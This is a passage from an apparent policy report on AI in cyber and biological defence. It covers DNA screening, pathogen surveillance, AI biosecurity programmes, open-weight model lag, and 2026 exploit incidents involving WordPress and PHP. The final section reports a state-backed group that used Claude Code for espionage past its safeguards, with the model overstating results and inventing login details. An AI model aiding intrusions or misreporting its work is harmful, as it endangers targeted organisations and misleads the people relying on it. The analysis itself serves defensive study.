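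Prioritisation takes fewer resources and could help sooner. The checkers in Anthropic's spring scan downgraded or rejected more than a third of the candidates that the model had rated high or critical, and OpenSSF also warns of inflated severity scores. A maintainer who trusts the model's ratings without checking them will spend time on minor flaws while serious ones remain unfixed. Someone who knows how people use the software can often rank the flaws better, so OSS Scanner lets maintainers explain their own severity rules.

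Teams need to coordinate when prioritising across projects, since several may scan the same program with similar models and report the same flaw. Infosecurity Magazine describes several alliances formed in 2026 to speed up repairs, including one for the financial industry, one introduced by the chip company NVIDIA, and Lightwell, a project from Red Hat and IBM. If members share their findings, one of them can check a flaw for everyone and send the maintainer a single report with a patch. Maintainers would be even more overloaded if each alliance sent its own reports.

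Anthropic's public fingerprints prove that the company had a particular report by a certain date, but another team can't use them to check whether it has found the same flaw, because even a slightly different description produces a completely different fingerprint. To compare findings, teams would need a trusted group that can read the actual reports. That group would hold a list of unpatched flaws in hundreds of important programs, so it would need strong security and a rule for deleting details once they are no longer useful.

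Information about real attacks would also help defenders decide which flaws to patch first. Since 11 September 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers to report vulnerabilities in their products that attackers are actively exploiting. Help Net Security explains that once a fix or workaround exists, and if the manufacturer agrees, the flaw appears in a public European database. An IT provider that can't install every patch within a week could start with the flaws listed there. It would still be reacting to attacks that had already begun, so this would limit the damage from slow patching but not replace faster patching.

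## Biological screening, surveillance and countermeasures in use

Public evidence on AI is thinner in biological defence than in cybersecurity, partly because a health agency can't count the pandemics it has prevented the way a software company can count the flaws it has patched. The evidence consists mostly of descriptions of tools, some operating figures from hospitals, and announcements of programmes too new to have results. AI's contribution varies by stage. The main shared tools for screening DNA orders work largely without it, surveillance teams use it for part of their analysis, and AI companies have made their biggest promises about vaccines and drugs.

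### Checking a DNA order without revealing it

A supplier that screens orders has to protect its customers' designs, some of which are trade secrets. Whoever maintains the list of dangerous sequences also has reason to protect it, because a complete, annotated list would be useful to an attacker. Two free tools handle these two concerns differently.

The Common Mechanism is open-source software from IBBIS, the non-profit that manages access to the redesigned-toxin data. Suppliers run it on their own computers, so they don't send orders to an outside service. The software compares each order with statistical profiles of genes from regulated pathogens and toxins. It then looks for the closest relative in public databases and checks whether the match is only a harmless gene that many organisms share. Since anyone can download the software, its reference data can include only what IBBIS is willing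 to publish.

SecureDNA, which a Swiss non-profit foundation runs, keeps both the order and the list private. In simplified form, it works like this:

1. The supplier's computer cuts the order into short overlapping pieces and turns each piece into a number, h.
2. It disguises h by raising it to a random power r, which it keeps secret, and sends h^r to SecureDNA's key servers.
3. The servers raise what they receive to their own secret power, k, and send back h^(rk).
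4. The supplier's computer reverses its own step, which leaves h^k, a fingerprint of the piece.
5. A separate server compares this fingerprint with the fingerprints of dangerous pieces, which SecureDNA calculated earlier with the same k.

All the arithmetic uses remainders, which makes it practically impossible to work out the secret powers when the numbers are large. A toy version uses remainders after division by 23, with h = 4, r = 3 and k = 5. The supplier computes 4³ = 64, which leaves 18, and sends the 18. The servers raise 18 to the fifth power, which leaves 3, and send that back. The supplier undoes its disguise by raising 3 to the fourth power, which gives 81 and leaves 12. This is the right fingerprint, because raising 4 directly to the fifth power gives 1,024, which also leaves 12. The supplier got it without seeing the 5 or revealing the 4 to the servers.

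Changing one letter of a piece of DNA produces an unrelated fingerprint, so SecureDNA also calculates fingerprints in advance for variants that would probably still work. This works better for known threats and their close relatives than for proteins that AI has thoroughly redesigned. SecureDNA's developers reported testing the system on 67 million base pairs (letters) of DNA made by suppliers in the United States, Europe and China. Nearly all real orders are harmless, so this kind of test measures false alarms much better than missed threats.

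Both tools depend on known sequences, which will matter more if people can design new organisms fairly easily. CSIS's *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism* considers such design well beyond the most advanced AI systems at the time of writing. Fourth Eon Biosecurity is building software that judges an ordered sequence by its likely function. It planned to test OpenAI's life-sciences model, GPT-Rosalind, for analysing sequences and writing threat assessments, according to OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense*. The Decoder's *OpenAI is giving away its life sciences AI model to help governments* reports that SecureDNA is using the model for screening. Neither organisation's error rate with the model is public, so it is too early to say whether the model catches dangerous orders more often than existing software does.

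### Suppliers that don't screen, and the rules for them

Even good screening software helps only if suppliers use it and act on its warnings. In 2006 a journalist at The Guardian bought a short, harmless stretch of smallpox DNA by post. In a much larger covert test, with results made public in 2024, MIT researchers ordered noninfectious pieces of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 suppliers, and 36 shipped them. A supplier might have shipped because its software missed the match or because its staff saw the match and trusted the customer, and better software would fix only the first problem.

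The test predates the update that Microsoft's team distributed, so suppliers may do better now. But an attacker needs only one careless supplier. As a made-up example, if 90% of suppliers screened perfectly and the rest didn't screen at all, someone who approached ten at random would have a 65% chance of finding at least one that didn't screen. Machines that make DNA in the buyer's own laboratory add another gap, because no order goes to a supplier and nothing is screened unless the manufacturer builds a check into the machine.

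By late 2026, the United States, the UK and the EU apparently had no general law in force requiring every supplier to screen. Separate laws restrict who can possess or export certain dangerous pathogens and some of their genetic material.

| Place | Main screening rule | Who has to follow it |
|---|---|---|
| United States | A 2024 framework for buyers with federal research funding. In May 2025 an executive order told officials to revise or replace it within 90 days, and they missed the deadline | At most, buyers who use federal money and the suppliers they choose. The order left the framework's status uncertain |
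| UK | Government guidance for suppliers and users | Nobody is legally bound |
| EU | Screening duties in the Biotech Act, which the European Commission proposed in December 2025 | Nobody, until the European Parliament and member states adopt the law and its duties take effect |

The UK government plans to decide within 12 months whether to give the guidance legal force, according to its July 2026 progress report, *UK Biological Security Strategy*. Officials have already surveyed suppliers and users to see how widely they follow it.

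A voluntary system puts careful suppliers at a disadvantage because they pay for checks and may lose impatient customers to rivals that skip them. A law requiring the checks would remove that disadvantage within one country. But the government would have to repeat covert tests like MIT's to find out whether suppliers complied, and it would have no power over suppliers abroad.

### Looking for a pathogen that nobody expected

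In metagenomic surveillance, a sequencing machine reads millions or billions of short genetic fragments, and software compares them with known genomes. Analysts look for known pathogens that are becoming more common or have turned up in an unusual place. They also look for fragments that join part of a known virus to foreign genetic material, which may be a sign of genetic engineering. A completely new pathogen is harder to recognise because its fragments match no known genome, but they should become more common every week as an outbreak grows.

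The Nucleic Acid Observatory, a programme of the US non-profit SecureBio, applies these ideas to wastewater. The following example uses invented numbers to show how a respiratory virus's tiny share of the fragments affects sensitivity, delay and cost.

Suppose that when 1% of a city's people become infected in a week, one sequenced fragment in ten million comes from the virus. One in ten of those viral fragments includes the part that shows someone altered the virus, and analysts want about three such fragments before they raise an alarm. Sequencing costs $1,000 per billion fragments.

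| Fragments sequenced per week | Weekly infections at the time of the alarm, in a city of one million | Sequencing cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 3,000 | $52,000 |
| 10 billion | 300 | $520,000 |
| 100 billion | 30 | $5.2 million |

If infections double every three days, they grow tenfold in about ten days. Each tenfold increase in sequencing therefore allows detection about ten days earlier. A programme that takes two weeks to collect, ship and analyse its samples could gain almost as much by cutting that time to four days, probably for far less money. AI can shorten the analysis and may recognise a suspicious pattern from fewer fragments, but it can't find a virus if the sequencer read none of its fragments.

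The best operating figures come from hospitals. The UK government reports that 18 National Health Service (NHS) sites use metagenomics to diagnose patients with severe respiratory illness, and it plans to expand to 30 sites. Diagnosis takes seven hours on average, compared with two to three days for standard tests. Doctors can use the result to choose a treatment the same day, so the system is useful even in years without a new pathogen.

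Eight large hospital sites also send data to mSCAPE, a national platform that looks for trends. Between October 2025 and March 2026, it received about 900 samples and detected microbes suspected of causing disease in more than 90% of them. This shows that the system works on seriously ill people, most of whom presumably had ordinary infections, but the figures don't measure how many infections a new virus would cause before anyone noticed. The seven hours also begin long after the outbreak does, because people must first catch the virus, become severely ill and reach a participating hospital.

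Wastewater could give an earlier signal because it also carries pathogens from people who never see a doctor. But the UK's new system, which covers 31 sites, tests for 12 priority pathogens, so a virus outside that list could go unnoticed. The government plans to sample more wastewater from towns, hospitals and transport, and to test the air in crowded places.

The UK Health Security Agency (UKHSA) already uses AI tools to study drug resistance in tuberculosis and to predict which strains of bird flu might jump to people. The bird flu tool could help officials decide which strain to make a vaccine against, but it also depends on the kind of knowledge that worries the scientists who want to restrict pathogen data. The government gives no accuracy figures for either tool.

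Once analysts find a suspicious organism, investigators need to know whether somebody made it. The UK has spent £1.5 million on research that has improved its ability to spot anomalies in genomes and to tell whether an organism grew in a laboratory. It has also worked with Canada's public health agency on a computer exercise in detecting genetic engineering. The laboratories involved expect to reach a basic operating capability in 2027, so this is still mostly a plan. The government admits that it has often been too cautious about adopting new technology. One of its programmes now rates how ready each tool is for deployment, as well as how mature the technology is.

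### Rosalind Biodefense

OpenAI launched Rosalind Biodefense in May 2026 to give biological defenders access to GPT-Rosalind, a model that the public can't freely use. The model, introduced in April, reasons about molecules, genes and disease. OpenAI pays for vetted developers to use it and helps them launch their tools. Academic, non-profit, government-affiliated and commercial teams from any country can apply. Separately, selected US government agencies and allied partners get access for approved public health and biodefence work. R&D World reports that OpenAI briefed the White House on its approach and was moving to bring in federal health agencies.

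The first partners described what they hoped to do.

| Partner | What it does | Intended use of GPT-Rosalind |
|---|---|---|
| Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory | Combines AI, supercomputer simulations and laboratory tests to develop countermeasures | Interpret complex data and choose stronger candidates |
| Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory | Builds a platform for engineering proteins | Screen altered enzymes faster, for treatments and for studying new threats |
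| Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI) | Funds vaccines against epidemic diseases | Speed up vaccine development, including for Ebola |

These are all aims, and OpenAI's announcement includes no measurement of how much faster any partner worked or how many more of its candidates succeeded. Shankar Sundaram, who directs Livermore's Bioresilience Incubator, wrote only that the work "may help" strengthen the scientific basis for biodefence.

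On 17 May 2026 the World Health Organization declared an international emergency over Bundibugyo virus disease in the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Uganda. Bundibugyo is one of several viruses that cause Ebola, and the licensed Ebola vaccines target a different one. CEPI's 100 Days Mission aims to have a vaccine ready within 100 days of recognising a new threat, so saving even a week would matter. But OpenAI's announcement shows only that CEPI got access to GPT-Rosalind during the outbreak. To establish that the model sped up a vaccine, CEPI would have to show which candidate the model helped to choose and how long the same step takes without it.

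Access to a better model also doesn't provide the rest of the outbreak response, such as surveillance, isolation and patient care, which a village without a clinic still needs. The UK sent money and expertise for these in the outbreak, and in June it promised up to £5 million for research on treatments and rapid tests for Bundibugyo.

### Where AI could shorten the search for a treatment

The clearest gain from AI so far may be that a larger share of designs work. In War on the Rocks' *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses*, a bioengineering researcher writes that this, not the quality of the best designs, is the biggest recent change in designing proteins that bind to a target. Suppose a laboratory can test five candidates in the first weeks of an outbreak. If each has a 10% chance of working (an invented figure), the chance that at least one works is 41%. If AI doubles each candidate's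 chance to 20%, the chance of at least one success rises to 67%. The trials take as long as before, but the laboratory is less likely to have to start again.

According to Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026), Anthropic announced in August that Claude had designed proteins that bind to 14 targets. Binding to a target is an early step in making a drug, and many molecules that bind later turn out to be unsafe or ineffective. Anthropic also said that it doesn't offer protein design to general users of its most capable model, because the same ability could help someone develop a weapon. Academic laboratories without special access may therefore not get this benefit.

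The UK government says a team at the University of Cambridge this year developed the first vaccine designed entirely by AI. The team wants it to protect against whole families of viruses, beginning with coronaviruses, even after they mutate. Such a vaccine would be unusually useful for biological defence because a country could test and stockpile it before knowing which virus was coming. The government calls the vaccine a significant development but reports no evidence that it protects people.

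The War on the Rocks article argues that defence against AI-assisted attacks should rest mainly on the ability to stop known viruses. It says AI can help moderately skilled people change existing viruses but can't invent a new one from nothing. If that is right, ordinary pandemic preparation will cover much of the risk, and money spent on it will be useful even if no attack comes. The argument weakens if models learn to design viruses that share little with known ones, but a broad vaccine and a factory that can quickly switch products would probably still be good investments.

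### The UK AI Biosecurity Lab

In October 2026 the UK government announced the AI Biosecurity Lab, which it describes as the world's first organisation dedicated to AI biosecurity. The lab will initially work on detecting new biological threats earlier and speeding up the development of vaccines, treatments and other countermeasures, according to The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain*, which appears to reproduce the government's description. The lab will be an independent non-profit with a scientific advisory committee. It will work with UKHSA, the animal and plant health agency and the defence laboratory, and with the medicines regulator on how to regulate drugs designed by AI.

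The UK government will provide £100 million for the AI Biosecurity Lab. OpenAI has committed another £100 million in computing and model credits, along with access to its most capable relevant models through Rosalind Biodefense. Anthropic has committed up to £100 million in model credits, access and technical support. Google DeepMind will collaborate on research and "look to provide" access to its models, and the British company Basecamp Research will share its biological models and expertise. The government will spend a further £65 million on surveillance and on countermeasures for priority pathogens, according to WAM's *UK to invest £100 mn in 'world first' AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026).

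Up to two-thirds of the lab's announced £300 million would therefore come from two companies, mostly as credits for their own models. The lab can't use credits to pay biologists, run animal studies or buy sequencing machines. The credits also cost the companies less than their face value if the companies charge much more for using a model than it costs to run. A fairer estimate of what the lab can spend freely is the £100 million in public money, plus whatever it raises from the philanthropists the government hopes will contribute.

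Depending on two suppliers has other risks. If the lab builds its outbreak software around one company's model, it will have to retest everything whenever the company retires that model or tightens its safeguards. The US government could also cut off access, as it did temporarily with Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which would be especially harmful during an outbreak. The lab could reduce these risks by making sure each important tool also runs on a second company's model, or on an open-weight model kept on its own computers, even if the results are somewhat worse.

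Staff may also find it awkward to criticise companies that provide most of their resources, which would matter if the lab advised ministers on how tightly to regulate biological AI. *UK vows 100 mn euros for biosecurity lab* (Reid, 2026) quotes praise for the project from Matt Clifford, who leads international affairs at Anthropic and used to be the Prime Minister's AI adviser. This shows how close the government and the companies are, though it doesn't mean anyone acted improperly. The government has kept the evaluation of models in a separate body, AISI, which received another £120 million in the same package, but that separation protects AISI's judgements better than the new lab's.

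The lab has a budget and a mission but no results yet. The NHS already records how quickly it diagnoses patients and what mSCAPE detects, so the lab could compare its tools against those figures to see whether they raise alarms earlier or improve diagnosis. Without one of those improvements, the number of credits the lab has spent would not be evidence of success.

### RAND's nine mitigations

RAND's August 2026 strategy combines nine measures and focuses on disasters at least ten times the scale of Covid-19 (RAND, 2026). It groups the measures roughly as follows.

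| Purpose | Number of measures | What they include |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict dangerous information and AI tools | 3 | Safeguards for open models, and managed access to sensitive AI systems |
| Restrict materials | 1 | Wider screening of products and customers |
| Deter attacks | 3 | Early warning, identifying the attacker, and rapid outbreak response |
| Detect misuse | 2 | Monitoring the use of AI models in real time, and sharing warning signs |

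If each measure independently stopped 30% of attempts (an invented figure), only about 4% would get past all nine. But some attackers can avoid several measures at once. A state programme may have its own models, scientists and DNA machines, so the four restrictions might do almost nothing to stop it. If only the other five worked, about 17% of attempts would get through. RAND therefore puts more weight on deterrence against states.

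Deterrence depends on other governments believing that a country has effective surveillance, vaccines and ways to trace an attacker, so announcing a programme may help deter attacks before the programme works well. Deterrence has little effect on attackers who expect to die or don't care who gets the blame.

### Pooling warning signs

RAND's strongest argument for new institutions is that people can spread their preparations across several companies. Homeland Security Newswire's *Building a Defense-in-Depth Biosecurity Strategy for the AI Era* summarises how someone might question different AI models, approach several DNA suppliers and buy materials from separate vendors. Each company would see something ambiguous, and only someone who saw all of it would notice the pattern.

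A calculation with invented numbers illustrates how much pooling records could help. Suppose that one customer in a million is malicious, and that an AI company, a DNA supplier and an equipment vendor each watch for a different warning sign. Each sign appears in 1% of innocent customers and 50% of malicious ones. A company acting alone would have to investigate about 10,000 innocent customers and would have an even chance of flagging the malicious one. If the three companies combined their records and the signs were independent, only about one innocent customer in the million would show all three.

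The pooled list is short enough for investigators to check carefully, but the malicious customer has only a 12.5% chance of being on it. Investigating anyone who shows two signs would raise that chance to 50%, but it would also make suspects of about 300 innocent people.

In practice, the signs won't be independent. A vaccine researcher may well ask a model about a virus, order some of its genes and buy the equipment to study them in the same month. Pooling the signs could therefore produce a list made up largely of legitimate virologists, the defenders that access programmes are meant to help. Investigators would need to know who already has approval for such work, so a record of vetted users, like those AI companies now keep, would be useful to DNA suppliers too.

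The companies would also have to recognise that three accounts belong to the same person. That requires sharing names or other identifying details, which customers may not have agreed to and privacy law may forbid. SecureDNA's method suggests a partial solution, in which companies compare disguised versions of customers' identities and reveal only the matches. This would fail if a person used a different name with each company, unless all the companies checked identity documents.

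Someone then has to run the system and decide when to call the police. RAND argues that no company, agency or country can build it alone, and that governments will need to clarify the law and coordinate internationally. It also warns that several of the measures it proposes would lose their effect if the United States acted by itself. A DNA supplier in a country that shares no data would be missing from the pooled record, so a careful attacker would have good reason to choose it.

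## Incidents and measurements of how attackers catch up

Companies can pool warning signs only if they have records of them. An attacker who runs a downloaded model on a private computer leaves no record with an AI company, and neither does one who learns about a flaw by reading the published fix. Other attackers misuse hosted models or obtain information meant only for defenders. Sharing less with defenders would prevent some of the attackers' gains, but they would make many of them anyway.

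### How far open-weight models trail

In July 2026, AISI compared two leading open-weight models with closed ones, whose developers keep the parameters private. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that the open models trail the best closed ones by four to seven months. AISI had measured a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025.

| Open-weight model | Test | Closest closed model | Lag |
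|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai | 70 short tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | The Last Ones, a simulated company network | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 70 short tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | The Last Ones | Did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Over 7 months |

Both open models did relatively worse on the long attack than on the short tasks. AISI has fewer simulated networks than short tasks, so it treats the longer lag as weaker evidence. It also can't tell whether a model that gets stuck lacks hacking skill or the ability to follow a long plan.

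Low prices partly make up for the lag. At advertised prices, one full run on the network cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could run V4-Pro about 70 times for the price of one Opus run, but this helps only if some runs get past the point where the model usually stops. Safeguards hardly affected AISI's tests, and RAND found that people can remove them from open-weight models easily and cheaply.

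Other measurements are broadly similar. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, put the lag on cyber tasks at six to seven months in October in *Open-weight models*, when GLM-5.3 was the leading open-weight model. It found an average lag of four months since January 2026 for AI abilities in general. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged GLM-5.2 to be probably the most capable open-weight model for cyber work when it was released, but well below the strongest closed American models.

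A lag measured in months compares today's open models with earlier closed ones, so it doesn't show when open models will match today's closed ones. If the four-to-seven-month lag had held for Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April, an open-weight equivalent would have appeared between early August and early November. AISI warns against such predictions because Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were unusually large advances that open developers might take longer to repeat. A later joint test by AISI and CAISI supports the warning. It found that Kimi K3, an open-weight model from Moonshot AI, beat GLM-5.2 but trailed the leading American models by a wide margin at developing exploits, The Decoder reported.

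Whether this lead is long enough depends on how quickly defenders use it. Suppose a defender finds a flaw on the day a new closed model is released, the maintainer takes two weeks to write a patch, and an IT provider takes three months to install it. The patch is installed after three and a half months, just before a comparable open-weight model is released if the lag is four months. If the defender finds the flaw two months later, the patch is installed after five and a half months, which is soon enough only if the lag is near the top of AISI's range. Many IT providers take longer than three months to install even critical patches.

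Access programmes for defenders probably have little effect on the lag, since Z.ai, DeepSeek and Moonshot train their own models and compete with American companies anyway. A programme could speed them up if someone used a restricted model's answers to train a rival model, but a rival company could collect far more answers from the versions sold to the public.

Defenders use open-weight models too. When OpenAI's models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. A critic in the same article replies that hospitals can't change their tactics within a week, as ransomware gangs can. Delangue's argument is strongest for protections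 that one company can update for everyone, and the critic's for protections that each hospital has to install itself.

### WordPress in July 2026

Hundreds of millions of websites run on WordPress, a program for publishing web pages. In July 2026, Adam Kues of the security company Searchlight Cyber used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra to find a way for a stranger to take over a WordPress site without logging in. Searchlight Cyber's *Exploit brokers pay $500,000 for a WordPress RCE* (2026) puts the cost of using the model at $25. The company says the search took about ten hours and the flaw was the first of its kind found in WordPress's core for almost a decade. The attack worked on a standard installation with no add-ons, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Build WordPress Exploit Using OpenAI's GPT*.

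The $25 doesn't include Kues's time and skill, and anyone who searches for such flaws will also pay for searches that find nothing. But even if only one search in 100 succeeded (an invented figure), each success would cost $2,500 in model fees, or 0.5% of the $500,000 reportedly paid by brokers who buy and resell exploits.

Wordfence's *wp2shell Aftermath* (2026) describes how WordPress released fixed versions on Friday 17 July and forced automatic updates. Searchlight Cyber held back the details over the weekend to give site owners time to upgrade. But two security companies, Calif and Hacktron, independently reproduced the whole attack that weekend, and people were sharing exploit code publicly within hours of the patch. Real attacks followed in less than two days, before Kues published his account on Monday 20 July.

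Withholding the account therefore gave defenders very little extra time, because skilled readers could learn enough from the patch. The forced updates probably helped more, since they protected owners who never read security advisories.

Kues's access to the model led to these attacks only indirectly. WordPress would have had to publish a patch no matter how Kues found the flaw, and attackers were comparing old code with new long before they had AI. Without the model, the flaw might have stayed hidden for longer, but if an attacker had discovered it, that might also have gone unnoticed for longer. An attacker who found it first with the same model could have used it against every WordPress site running the affected versions, with no patch available.

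### PHP from July to October 2026

The PHP case took much longer and went less smoothly. PHP is the programming language behind about 70% of websites, including all WordPress sites. Its maintainers had known since 2024 about a problem that occurs when PHP runs out of memory, but had found neither a way to exploit it nor a complete fix. The dates below come mainly from Xataka's *Los fallos críticos de PHP acaban de hacerse públicos*, which draws on the PHP Foundation's chronology, and from Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says ChatGPT Sol helped uncover critical PHP flaws*.

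| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 30 July | At the PHP Foundation's request, Calif begins to audit PHP with OpenAI's tools |
| 11 August | Calif reports a way to take over a server, and OpenAI independently traces it to the same cause |
| 24 August | Wiz reports the results of its own investigation, which it began on 19 August |
| 17 October | A decoy server run by Amazon records an attempt to exploit the flaws |
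| 20 October | The flaws' identifiers leak, and the Foundation moves the release from 22 to 21 October |
| 21 October, about 02:00 UTC | Further attempts reach Amazon's decoys |
| 21 October, 07:41 UTC | The security company Chainguard publishes software that contains the fix |
| 21 October, 14:00 UTC | The Foundation releases the patches |
| 23–24 October | Intruders use the flaws to take over 25 firewall and management servers |

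The patch came 71 days after Calif's report. OpenAI attributes the delay to the complexity of the repair, which required major changes to PHP's engine. The Foundation also has very few people to do such work. Tom's Hardware's *Lack of staff and funding* reports that executive director Elizabeth Barron is its only full-time employee and works with 14 mostly part-time contractors. The Foundation said that not dealing with the underlying problem sooner was a "structural failure".

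Cloudflare, which filters traffic for many websites, could protect its customers before they had a patch. It switched on new firewall rules about nine hours before the announcement, including for customers on its free plan, according to The Vanguard USA's *PHP2Shell*. Cloudflare counted thousands of attempts to exploit the flaws in the ten hours before the announcement, and its rules were on for most of that time. The rules only protect sites whose traffic goes through Cloudflare, but the owners of those sites didn't have to do anything.

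Many other organisations shut down their sites. The NCSC told those that couldn't patch immediately to consider taking systems offline, and CERT-EU suggested isolating them from public networks (ITPro, *Update issued for critical PHP vulnerabilities*). The UK took 32 government services offline, largely as a precaution. The US economic database FRED also went down (Richter, 2026, *AI Found Catastrophic Vulnerabilities in PHP, Running on 70% of All Websites*). Australia's cyber security agency took down the website with its own advice on the flaws (ITPro, *The PHP incident offers some important lessons for IT leaders*).

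The published fix creates a lasting risk for sites on old versions of PHP, because attackers can study it for as long as they like. Nearly 73% of PHP installations were running versions that the project no longer supports, according to Tom's Hardware. Some Linux distributions and hosting companies add the fix to old versions themselves, so fewer than 73% of installations will stay vulnerable. Owners of the remaining installations will have to upgrade, which may break their sites.

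### Whether the PHP attacks began before the patch

Someone tried to exploit the flaws at least four days before the patch, but no attack before the patch is confirmed to have succeeded. Amazon detected the attempt on 17 October through MadPot, its network of decoy servers. It thinks an attacker was responsible because the connection came through a commercial service that hides users' identities. Amazon couldn't tell whether this or any other early attempt would have worked on a real system, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempt Detected Four Days Before Disclosure*. Barron said she knew of no successful attack before the fix.

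Chainguard's chief executive, Dan Lorenc, apologised for publishing early. He then told Politico that Chainguard had done so because attackers were already exploiting the flaws, a claim that others dispute, according to Adevărul's *Culisele breșei din limbajul de programare PHP*. Amazon's evidence supports his claim only in showing that attempts to exploit the flaws had begun.

The first confirmed successful attacks came after the patch. Root.cz's *PHP2Shell je nyní úspěšně zneužíván v reálném prostředí* reported on 26 October that an attacker had taken control of a decoy run by the researcher Adel Karimi, and that a second expert had confirmed it. The break-ins of 23–24 October affected Palo Alto Networks devices in the United States, Japan, Taiwan and South Korea. The security company Dream investigated them and suspects a Chinese state group. The attackers gained lasting access to the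 internal network of a US government organisation. Palo Alto Networks' researchers verified Dream's findings on 29 October, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese Actor Compromises US Government Network Via Chained PHP2Shell*.

About 0.02% of Palo Alto's customer devices were affected, all with management pages open to the internet. On 25 November, the company fixed another flaw that the intruders had combined with the PHP flaws. Infosecurity Magazine's *Palo Alto Fixes Fragnesia Kernel Bug Chained With PHP2Shell in Firewall Attacks* reports that customers who had already installed the company's PHP fix were protected against this method of attack.

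Three weeks after the patch, attackers had made millions of attempts but only a handful of confirmed break-ins, and some experts thought the threat had been exaggerated. A common memory protection makes the flaws hard to exploit remotely. Yotam Perkal of Pluto Security said that most of the exploit code circulating, much of it written mainly by AI, didn't work reliably on real systems (TechRadar's *AWS says hackers tried to exploit PHP security issues days before fix*). However, the security company VulnCheck got an exploit to work with that protection on.

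### What AI contributed to the PHP flaws

AI helped defenders work out what an attacker could do with the flaws. The maintainers had been stuck on the problem since 2024, and Calif had a practical attack within two weeks of starting its audit. Sagi Tzadik of Wiz said that the bug had gone unfixed because an attacker couldn't use it, "at least, not a human one". But the security consultant Daniel Card told ITPro that a human decided where to look, and Calif's Ryan Austin warned that no model finds every bug "with simple prompts".

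Much less is known about the role of AI in the attacks. Xataka points out that there is no evidence that a model was behind the attempt on 17 October. Dream lists the Chinese language models DeepSeek and Kimi among the tools the intruders used against Palo Alto's devices, but it also describes considerable preparation and laboratory testing. The models may have saved a skilled team some time without being essential to the attack.

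Attackers will probably get comparable models within months, which weakens the argument raised by Tom's Hardware that the flaws would have been harmless without AI and that the defenders' research therefore created the danger. GPT-5.6 Sol was in use by July 2026, so with AISI's lag of four to seven months, an open-weight model of similar ability would arrive between November 2026 and February 2027. By that rough estimate, PHP's patch came out between a few weeks and four months before attackers could have found the same flaws with a model that nobody monitors. OpenAI and Wiz also found the problem independently of Calif within two weeks of its report, which suggests that once models are good enough, several groups may find the same flaw at about the same time.

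Defenders' research still increased the danger in one respect by making the problem widely known before most owners could fix it. Whether the research was worth that added danger depends on how many owners install the patch before better exploits appear.

### How quickly a fix becomes an exploit

The table compares four flaws that people found with AI in 2026, including the NGINX and RouterOS cases described earlier.

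| Software | Patch released | First known attack or attempt | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| NGINX | 13 May | 16 May | 3 days after the patch |
| WordPress | 17 July | By 19 July | Less than 2 days after |
| RouterOS | 3 September | By 2 September | At least 1 day before |
| PHP | 21 October | 17 October | 4 days before |

These cases are well known partly because they interested attackers, so a typical flaw may go unattacked for much longer, or forever. The delays also aren't directly comparable, because the RouterOS attackers took over real routers, while the first attempt on PHP reached only a decoy. Four cases are too few to show a trend, so the shorter delays further down the table may be a coincidence.

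Amazon sees many more attacks than this and believes the delay is shrinking. Its chief information security officer, CJ Moses, said most of the exploitation Amazon observed used to come after someone published demonstration code. He thinks AI tools now help people with less technical knowledge produce new exploits quickly, according to Mynet's *Dünyayı alarma geçirmişti! 'PHP' krizinde çarpıcı detay*. Cloudflare saw tens of thousands of attempts in the first 45 minutes after the PHP announcement and hundreds of thousands within two hours. These counts show how quickly attackers can automate attempts, but they don't measure how long attackers need to make the attempts work.

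An experiment that Epoch AI published on 29 October tests the process more directly. Epoch used GLM-5.3 on security fixes for the Firefox browser that were already public but had not yet reached users in an update. The model turned them into working exploits for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. Because GLM-5.3 is an open-weight model, anyone can use it this way, whatever limits American companies put on their own models.

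This result is worrying because Firefox, with its automatic updates, is one of the better cases for defenders. Those updates can't protect anyone between the day a fix becomes visible and the day the update ships. A developer like Mozilla could keep security fixes private until the update is ready, or ship updates more often. Volunteer projects that do all their work in public would find it harder to hide a fix.

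Keeping powerful models away from defenders would not stop attackers from studying patches. Restricting models that are good at reading patches could help, but only until an open-weight model can do the same. GLM-5.3 apparently could already do this for Firefox.

### Misuse of hosted models

The best-known case of attackers using a hosted model is an espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. Anthropic attributed it with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it calls GTG-1002. The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. It succeeded in a few cases. Anthropic noticed the activity in mid-September, banned the accounts and notified the affected organisations.

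Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and made a few important decisions in each operation. It also reported that Claude often overstated what it had achieved and sometimes invented results, such as login details that didn't work, so the attackers had to check its claims, much as defenders have to check AI-written bug reports.

Independent researchers doubted parts of this account. Anthropic had not published the technical traces, such as addresses and file signatures, that other security teams use to look for the same intruder and confirm a report. Security researcher Dan Tentler questioned how attackers could get so much more out of the models than everyone else did. Others pointed out that the group had relied mostly on existing hacking tools, and that security companies had been automating parts of this work for years.

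These objections cast much more doubt on the 80–90% figure than on the campaign's existence. Only Anthropic could see the group's conversations with Claude, and the percentage depends on how the company counted the work. A person who spends ten minutes picking the right target may contribute more to an intrusion than a model that spends hours scanning computers. Anthropic had a commercial reason to present its model as powerful, but it was also admitting that its safeguards had failed.

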